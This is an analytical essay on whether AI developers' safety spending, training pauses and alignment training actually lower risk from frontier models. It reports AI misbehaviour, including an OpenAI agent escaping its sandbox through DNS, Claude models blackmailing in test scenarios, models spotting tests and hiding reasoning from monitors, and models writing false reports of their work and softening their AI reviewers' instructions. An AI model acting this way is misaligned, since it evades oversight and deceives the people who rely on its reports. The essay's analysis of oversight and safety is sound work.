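Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has broken down spending at three developers. Its figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from documents they published when they went public in January 2026. For Anthropic, it relied on press reports and called its estimates "somewhat speculative".

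| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| Computing for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

This breakdown separates computing for research from computing for serving customers, as a good denominator should. It has no category for safety, so an alignment experiment and a test of a new training method both count as research.

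A later leak shows how far off such estimates can be. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, which implies expenses of about $12.7 billion, or $3 billion more than Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI had started from a measure of losses that leaves out depreciation and perhaps also pay in shares, which probably explains much of the gap. Its figure for computing was closer, at $6.8 billion against the leaked $7.33 billion. With the larger total, research computing falls from 42 to 32 per cent of expenses. A safety share calculated from Epoch AI's total would have been almost a third too high.

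Publications are easier to count than spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety research if its probability of being about safety rounded up to 1, then fitted a curve to safety research's share of each company's publications over time. Anthropic's share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly.

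Finke called the result an accurate measurement with a dubious connection to the question of interest, and noted that the companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly overlapped. Titles can also be misleading, and a blog post about a small experiment counts as much as a two-year project.

Readers who commented on Finke's article raised two stronger objections. The program had missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, and this omission could explain part of the apparent decline. Finke agreed to add the blog in a second version. Another reader pointed out that leading developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal of science that has little to do with such models, which lowers its safety share.

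Selective publication can make safety's share of a developer's research look much larger than it is. If a developer completed 10 pieces of safety research and 100 of capability research, then published all of the safety work and 10 pieces of the capability work, safety would make up half of its publications but 9 per cent of its research. A company could double its safety share in such a count by keeping more of its capability work secret.

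The decline at Anthropic may still be partly real. The company had a safety team before it had a product (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), and it has since grown to more than 5,000 employees. A safety team could grow every year and still become a smaller part of such a company.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson looked at headcounts instead of spending. Her "rough estimate" (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, 2026) was that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. Three hundred people would be less than 6 per cent of the staff that Anthropic alone had six months later. If she is even roughly right, safety specialists are a small minority in the industry.

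Any outside headcount of safety staff depends on who has "safety" in a job title or public profile, so it misses engineers who spend half their time on safeguards and includes people whose work never reaches a model. Olson also compares investment in safety roles with spending on making systems more powerful. If the capability figure includes computing and the safety figure covers only people, the comparison leaves out the computing that safety researchers use and exaggerates the gap.

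### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its computing

The best-known public promise about safety resources came in July 2023, when OpenAI said it would give 20 per cent of the computing it had "secured to date" to a new team called Superalignment, to be used over four years. The team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, aimed to work out within that time how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

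OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Many people remember the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing, which would have been much more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date. The team would get 20 units in total, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company acquired another 900 units over the four years, the team's 20 would be 2 per cent of the full 1,000. OpenAI didn't publish how much computing it had secured. It also left unclear whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received, and whether the team would get an equal amount each year.

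Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20 per cent.

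Leike's statement and Kahn's sources are good evidence that the team was short of computing. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI could have given most of the computing later. Other groups at OpenAI have also continued alignment research. If the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 was worth $1 billion, a fifth of it, spread over four years, would cost $50 million a year, or 1 per cent of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate for research computing in 2024. A company of that size could have kept or ignored the promise since then without outsiders being able to tell which.

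The pledge might have slowed capability work if OpenAI's total computing power had stayed fixed, because chips in use for alignment research can't train a larger model at the same time. But OpenAI kept adding computing power, so it could have given the team everything it promised and still expanded capability work every year. The power company would be doing the same if it promised its wind research centre a fifth of this year's budget while building a second coal plant.

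### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The institute's survey also asked companies for their plans to keep AGI controllable. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In reply, OpenAI cited a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The Foundation announced the commitment in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and the Foundation received about 26 per cent of the new company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It said the money would go to health and curing diseases, and to "AI resilience", which it compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up to protect hospitals, banks and power grids on the internet. The announcement didn't divide the sum between the two areas or set a date for spending it.

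Much of this money will therefore have nothing to do with controlling AGI. Curing a disease would do great good, but it would not make a model easier to shut down. Spending on resilience is more relevant, because better defences against cyberattacks may reduce the damage done by a misused or uncontrolled model, and some grants might support research on control itself. Without dates, the annual spending is also unclear. If half of the money went to resilience, that would be $2.5 billion a year over five years, or $500 million a year over 25 years.

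Adding the commitment to OpenAI's safety spending would also mix two organisations. A grant from the Foundation does not pass through the company's research budget, so it cannot count towards the share of that budget spent on safety. The Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so its ability to give depends on the company's value, which success in capability work would tend to increase.

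This is a side activity by the definitions used for the power company. It could be extremely valuable, since even $500 million a year would pay for a lot of research that no developer controls. But the question was about OpenAI's own future systems, and the company could carry out the whole commitment without changing how it trains or releases any of them. OpenAI does other work on controlling its models, so it may have a plan, but the answer offered a large sum for good causes instead of a description of that plan.

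### Why a larger safety share need not mean less risk

Suppose a developer discloses everything, uses one definition throughout and lets an auditor check the figures. It spends 2 units out of 100 on safety in one year and 6 out of 200 in a later year. Its safety spending has tripled, and safety's share of the total has risen from 2 to 3 per cent. Its other spending has grown from 98 units to 194, so the gap between safety and other spending has widened from 96 units to 188.

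The developer can truthfully advertise both the tripling and the higher share, although it spent 24 extra units on other things for every extra unit it spent on safety. Very different decisions could have produced almost the same share.

| What changed | Safety spending | Other spending | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Both grew | 6 | 194 | 3% |
| Only safety grew | 3 | 98 | 3% |
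| Only other spending shrank | 2 | 65 | 3% |
| Both halved | 1 | 49 | 2% |

If other spending shrank because the developer cancelled a dangerous training run, that would be substitution, but the safety share would be the same as if the developer had merely hired more safety researchers. In the last row, the developer halves its core operation by training half as many models, but its safety share stays the same because it also needs half as many tests.

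Estimating risk from spending requires knowing how much risk the other spending creates and how much of it the safety work removes. Suppose that risk before safeguards rises in line with other spending, from 98 to 194, and that the original 2 units of safety work removed a tenth of it, leaving about 88. If the later 6 units remove a quarter, the remaining risk is about 146, well above the original 88. If they remove 60 per cent, it is about 78. Remaining risk falls only if the later safety work removes more than about 55 per cent, and an outsider cannot tell from a budget whether it does.

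The assumption that risk follows spending could also overstate or understate the danger. The added danger might be small if the extra 96 units went on chips to serve more customers with the same model, but very large if a few of them went on a training run that gave a model a new ability to design weapons. The effect of safety spending varies just as much, since a cheap fix that engineers apply to every model can remove more risk than an expensive research programme whose results nobody uses.

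## Checking whether training and release decisions changed

Outsiders can check a developer's decisions about particular models more easily than its budget. One such decision is whether to change its plans when a test or an accident shows that a model may be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so several times in 2026. Both have also weakened earlier promises to pause, as have Google DeepMind and Meta.

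### What to ask about a pause

Did a safety finding delay, restrict, shrink or stop the training or release of a model? If so, how long did the change last, what did the company give up, and what would it have done otherwise?

The last question is usually the hardest. Suppose the power company shuts its coal plant for two weeks after a filter fails. The plant emits 80 units of soot a year, so the shutdown avoids about 3 units. But it avoids nothing if the plant was due for two weeks of maintenance anyway, or if the company burns extra coal afterwards to catch up.

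Developers can't catch up in quite the same way, because two weeks of idle chip time can't be recovered. A complete stop therefore reduces the amount of training, at least until the developer buys more chips, but a partial stop may not, because the developer can use the chips for another project.

A delay can also reduce risk if engineers use the time to improve the safeguards. It then works as a safeguard on the core, even if the training run that follows is as large as the company originally planned.

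### OpenAI's pauses and its ban on internet access

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates OpenAI's first halt to July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. He counts only one halt before the one in September, so both accounts may describe the same response. OpenAI stopped only some of this training, so it could have moved the freed chips to the rest, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

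More is known about the September pause. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) got around the network limits of its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was running it. The agent reached a public chatbot through a poorly filtered connection to DNS, the internet's address system. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models and stopped running them with tools. It resumed on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

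This pause does well on the test. It followed a specific finding and interrupted work in progress, so it was probably not a planned lull. It lasted six days if it began with OpenAI's announcement on 25 September, or 11 if it began on the day of the escape, as OpenAI later said. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running, so the company mainly lost research time.

OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened, although the run already penalised such escapes. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task. Abandoning a run late can waste a lot of computing. But replacing it with a safer one is a safeguard on the core, unless the new run is also smaller.

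Outside pressure may have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause. Condon reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left OpenAI to judge whether it had met that condition.

In October OpenAI announced a longer-lasting change. It would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This is a safeguard on the core, since OpenAI can train as many models as before, but each has fewer ways to do harm outside the company during training. Models that practise without the live internet may learn to use it less well. The safeguard also depends on enforcement, since September's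 agent was already in an environment that was supposed to limit its access.

Anthropic made a similar change to its testing in October, when it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The suspension would not by itself have prevented three earlier escapes that Anthropic found when it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. Those happened during tests with outside partners, where someone had set up the network barriers wrongly.

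According to 北京商报, Anthropic responded to the earlier escapes by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams. It also froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. The pause sounds like substitution, but non-essential training is presumably what Anthropic could most easily spare.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

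Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers in the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also wrote working attacks that exploited them, in some cases for under $50 a run. A public release would have given criminals the same ability.

Anthropic instead gave a preview version to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme. It later extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned from other customers in the meantime.

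The restriction did change the release, and it reduced the number of people who could misuse the model. It did not reduce training, because Anthropic had already built Mythos, and it did little about the risk that someone might steal the model or that the model might misbehave inside Anthropic. Someone who counts release as the core operation could call the restriction substitution for as long as it lasted. Here it counts as a safeguard, because the main question is whether a developer trains fewer or less dangerous models.

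In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model under export-control rules, citing national security. The government later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's latest Sol model. Those orders may have reduced risk, but they are not evidence that either company was willing to hold a model back. Anthropic had already shown that it thought the safeguards were good enough when it released Fable 5.

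### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage of training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the industry to slow down.

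Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model to gain time to align it better and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal the model. No incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is not good enough. So Anthropic acted because it judged that existing safeguards fell short, which is harder for outsiders to check than an incident such as a model escaping from a sandbox.

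Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay is real, Anthropic would give up nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors were evidently not alarmed, though shares rise for many reasons.

It is unclear what Anthropic would have done without the pause. StanislavKrym posted Amodei's statement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to use the time and chips for the later stages of training them, which would make the "delay" part of the normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That is some reassurance,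 but the announcement could be honest and Anthropic could still be using the chips for other capability work. A planned start date recorded before the decision and a log of how the chips were used from November to January would resolve most of the doubt.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other safety projects. This is better evidence of a change in the core operation than hiring 100 new safety researchers would be, because it takes people away from capability work. A hundred people are only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's staff, but probably a much larger share of those three teams. If the company hires replacements, though, capability work will soon return to its former size.

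Under a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose much less than two weeks of progress. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, they would lose 2.8 days' worth of work at the old speed. The company calls the rule experimental. Its main value may be that staff have two weeks to find problems before the model influences its successors.

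All this happened while Anthropic's capability work was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year before. A company working at that speed could make no progress for six weeks and still achieve about 1.8 times as much in a year as it had at the old speed.

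Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, thinks the steps go in the right direction but not far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. If he is right, a six-week delay is far too short, but it could still be genuine.

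### Weaker promises to pause

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse the change but does not recommend this to OpenAI or Meta, so the four cases may differ in seriousness.

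Anthropic's change is the easiest to trace. Its 2024 policy kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3, from February 2026, replaced that with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the whole industry. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

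The new policy still contains promises to delay, but each has conditions. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
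| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These conditions leave a large gap, because neither of the first two promises applies if one competitor is close behind and careless. That may well be the most dangerous situation, and having a competitor close behind is normal by Amodei's account, in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second promise also needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor's safeguards, which companies seldom publish in enough detail. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to determine which situation applies.

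Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in situations where it hasn't promised to, and the current version adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The November delay is an example. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and security before training the next generation, which is close to what the old policy required. So Anthropic seems to have chosen to do something like what it had stopped promising to do. The difference between a voluntary delay and a promised one matters when delaying becomes more expensive, because a company can drop a voluntary delay without breaking its word.

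### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 filing suggests that the pressure against a delay could be strong. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic will allow outside evaluators into the company but will not slow down alone. He also reads "closing the loop", or having AI develop better AI, as the core of its business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

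The six-week delay came a month later, so Anthropic has since been willing to slow one part of its work without waiting for others. It has not given up the larger plan. The 14-day wait would slightly slow the use of new models in capability research but not prevent it.

Anthropic amended the S-1 twice before the share sale. It warned in the first amendment that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-assisted research, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It stated in the second, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the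 later one is about where the research is heading.

The threshold is high. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. At double speed, two years of progress happen in one. If more computing and better methods together normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the speed of progress makes it 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective.

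In July Anthropic narrowed this definition so that steady or slowing progress no longer counts, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Companies can use such revisions to avoid triggering their own rules, but Anthropic concluded four months later that it had met the revised threshold anyway.

Reaching this level does not automatically stop anything. Anthropic's plan at this level includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of Claude's behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review. The logs and security work could become strong safeguards on the core. Anthropic recommends a more demanding standard for the industry as a whole, under which a developer would have to make a strong argument that its users, staff and models are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to stop training if it cannot make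 that argument.

### Why a pause might depend on competitors

Anthropic's reason is that the risk to the public depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Similarly, when the power company closed its coal plant, total pollution did not fall if an equally dirty plant nearby made up the supply.

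This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a short pause, because a developer with a lead of several months can stop for a few weeks and still be ahead. By the policy's own account, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". A company that pauses also keeps its safety researchers and existing models, although over time it may find it harder to study the most advanced systems and pay for the work.

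The institute's reviewers called the weaker pledges a "moving goalpost" and thought they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their judgement therefore calls for some care, but Anthropic's own text confirms the change in its case.

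The main danger of conditional promises is a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards because it expects the others to. If two developers each promise to stop if the other does, they both keep their promise whether they both stop or both carry on. The promise is broken only if one stops and the other doesn't follow. Anthropic hopes that its conditions will help prevent such a race by rewarding competitors who can demonstrate good safeguards. They might, but only if the companies can check one another's claims, and a company that wants to carry on can always decide that the evidence is insufficient.

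Amodei believes that setting an example works better than this suggests. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices because these attract staff and customers. He admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's lead pushes others to race on capability as well as on safety, which does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate. A useful test of the two views would be whether the November delay leads any competitor to delay a training run.

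Several companies have said they would support a joint pause. In June 2026 Anthropic made its support conditional on several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopping on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Within days, OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But no company offered to pause first. The Future of Life Institute notes that the proposals leave open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Until those points are settled, supporting a joint pause commits a developer to almost nothing.

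### How the cases compare

The table treats a brief stop as substitution only for the time it lasted.

| Case | Duration | Class | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's partial pause, August | Two weeks | Unclear | OpenAI could have moved the chips to training that continued |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Six days from the announcement, 11 from the escape | Substitution | OpenAI interrupted the training of its latest models after an escape |
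| OpenAI's replacement of the abandoned run | Lasting | Safeguard on the core | A new run with more safeguards takes the old one's place |
| OpenAI's ban on internet access in training | Open-ended | Safeguard on the core | The ban does not limit the number or size of training runs |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access in internal evaluations | Open-ended | Safeguard on the core | It makes tests safer but does not limit training |
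| Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos | Temporary | Safeguard on the core | Anthropic had already trained the model, and later released a successor |
| US order to suspend Fable 5 | Not stated | Safeguard on the core, imposed from outside | The government made the decision after Anthropic had released the model |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Unclear | Outsiders don't know the original schedule or what the chips did instead |
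| Anthropic's transfer of over 100 staff | Not stated | Unclear | Anthropic may or may not replace them |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Each new frontier model | Unclear | The rule is experimental, and its effect on capability research is unknown |
| Weaker pause pledges at four companies | Lasting | Unclear | The promises changed, but outsiders can't tell whether a run went ahead that the old ones would have stopped |
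| Support for a joint pause | No start date | Side activity | No company has to slow down unless others agree |

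## Judging whether safety work lowers the risk from frontier models

A developer that pauses for a few weeks spends most of the year making its models more capable, so its claim to be safe rests mainly on the safety work it does along the way. A critic could compare that work to the power company's wind research centre. The comparison has three premises:

- Capability work creates the risk, as burning coal creates soot.
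- Safety work leaves that risk in place, as the research centre leaves the coal plant running.
- Ratings credit the safety work anyway.

The premise about capability work is fairly sound, and the one about ratings is partly true, since the AI Safety Index gives some credit for research. The claim that safety work leaves the risk in place is the weakest, because developers build much of that work into the models they sell, though it is harder to say how much risk this removes.

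### Whether capability work creates the risk

Models that are better at most tasks also tend to know more that would help an attacker. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that chat models' general ability correlated with their knowledge of subjects related to weapons and hacking, at 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Those models are long out of date, but Anthropic's Mythos, which wrote working attacks on major operating systems, fits the pattern.

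Greater ability can also weaken a safeguard. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning models write out before they answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In this respect the AI case is worse than the coal case, because burning more coal doesn't normally reduce the share of soot that a filter catches.

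In other respects, the risk from frontier models is easier to reduce than pollution. Soot harms people as soon as it leaves the chimney, but a trained model harms nobody until someone uses it, steals it or loses control of it, so there are more places to put a safeguard. Some risks, such as accidental mistakes, also fall as models become more capable.

### If one developer stopped

Capability work might create risk across the industry even if no single developer could lower that risk by stopping. Anthropic uses this argument against pausing alone, and some invented numbers show when it holds.

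Suppose a careful developer does 10 units of capability work a year, each carrying 0.5 units of risk, for a total of 5. Each unit of its competitors' work carries 1 unit of risk. If the developer stops and competitors replace all 10 units, risk rises to 10. If they replace only 4, it falls to 4. Stopping lowers risk if the share of the developer's work that competitors replace is smaller than the developer's risk per unit divided by theirs, which is one half in this example.

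A developer that argues against stopping therefore needs evidence that competitors would do most of the capability work it gave up and are considerably less careful. If it is no safer than its rivals, it can claim at most that stopping would make no difference. And if rivals are racing mainly to keep up with the leader, they might do less capability work once the leader stops.

The US government's order suspending Fable 5 is a fairly clean test because the decision came from outside the company. If competitors enlarged their training runs or cut their testing to win Anthropic's customers, that would support the argument. If the customers moved to existing models, that would show that use shifts between companies, but not that training does.

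Developers also argue that they need frontier models to study the dangers of frontier models. For example, researchers can't learn to monitor unwritten reasoning in a model that isn't capable of it. But a lot of safety research doesn't need the newest model. When Anthropic researchers studied why Claude models sometimes tried to blackmail people in tests, they worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the company then applied what they learned to later models.

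Frontier models can also be useful researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and flattery. Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the smaller model for about half an hour and tried to improve on the result. The best methods also worked on a test that Claude had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

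That is strong evidence that capable models can speed up safety research where good tests already exist. It is weaker evidence that they can help with dangers nobody knows how to measure, and a model that can do safety research can probably do capability research as well. The argument would be stronger if researchers kept finding dangers in frontier models that they had looked for and missed in less capable ones, and weaker if methods developed on older models kept working on new ones. Even at its strongest, it justifies having a frontier model to study, but not releasing it to the public or immediately starting on the next one.

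### Safety training in the models sold

Unlike the wind research centre, a safety team can change how the product itself behaves for every customer. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Anthropic researchers (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes how blackmail behaviour was changed in this way.

Researchers tested models in fictional scenarios where the model, acting on its own with access to tools such as email, could reach a goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples, whose size they measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

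| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing in scenarios very similar to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the model reasoning about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

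The models in the last two rows have almost the same test score, but the scores are not equally good evidence of safety. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. The model that learned by advising users did best in that audit, although its training looked nothing like the tests.

The same thing happened in a model that Anthropic sold. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested, which is another reason to distrust its good results. Both explanations could be true, and either would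 mean that the score made the model look safer than it was.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) and stories about AI systems behaving well, none of which contained test-like scenarios. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage used exercises meant to make the model less harmful. Training meant to make a model more capable might have reduced the benefit more.

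Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, so they count as a safeguard on its core product. They are also the best single piece of evidence against the claim that safety work leaves the risk in place. But most of the experiments used smaller models, and the company was testing its own products. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

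Seven months later, Lindsey, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which some kinds of training also failed to carry over. But it suggests that researchers can't yet reliably repeat the success of the training on advice.

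Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. So the new training did not prevent serious misbehaviour. These incidents don't show whether it made misbehaviour rarer, because models were also doing more work, with more freedom, than a year before.

Researchers disagree about how well current models behave outside tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) called most of them "pretty well aligned" and worried mainly about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws on everyday use, judges them much more harshly. It found that models sometimes wrote convincing reports of work they had not done, and that when they set up other AI systems to review their work, they sometimes gave instructions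 that made the reviews less critical. Unlike an attack on a stranger's computer, which gets into the news, a false progress report may never be noticed, so a count of known incidents would miss much of this behavior.

The most useful evidence would be the rate of misbehaviour per task in ordinary use, measured the same way across several generations of models and checked by someone outside the company. A falling rate would support the case for safety training. If test scores improved while the rate stayed the same, the training would look more like a corporate policy document that raises a company's rating without changing what happens at its plants.

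### Methods that other developers can use

If a power company invented a cheap chimney filter and published the design, total soot could fall even if the company's own plant stayed dirty. Published safety research might work the same way. For example, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, with code, for training a model on documents about its intended behaviour before teaching it how to act. Two models that later received identical training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

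After a group publishes a method, another developer still has to adopt it and get it to work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an attempt to do this with a method from another group, Tice and colleagues. The researchers took a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one version on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose to behave well. They trained a second version on documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then received the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

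On multiple-choice questions close to the documents' content, the three versions ranked in the expected order, and the version given documents describing good behavior answered best. On most conversation tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one given no extra documents. When the models carried out tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

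This seems to conflict with Anthropic's success with stories and documents. The amount of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic saw a benefit from as few as 14 million tokens of stories. Unlike OpenAI's documents, Anthropic's described the character of a particular model, and many of its stories explained why a character acted as it did. OpenAI also trained its model on mathematics, coding and reasoning after the documents, without the harmlessness exercises that Anthropic used.

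The failed attempt still has some value to other developers, who now know they can't rely on this version of the method. Credit for published research would be easier to defend if several developers had adopted a method and their own models had improved on tests that the inventors did not design, and harder if most methods were never used or worked only at the company that invented them.

Published safety research can also help capability work, though a filter design does not. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that teaching a system to learn what people value may require it to understand human psychology very well, which would make it more capable in general.

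### Safety scores that rise with general ability

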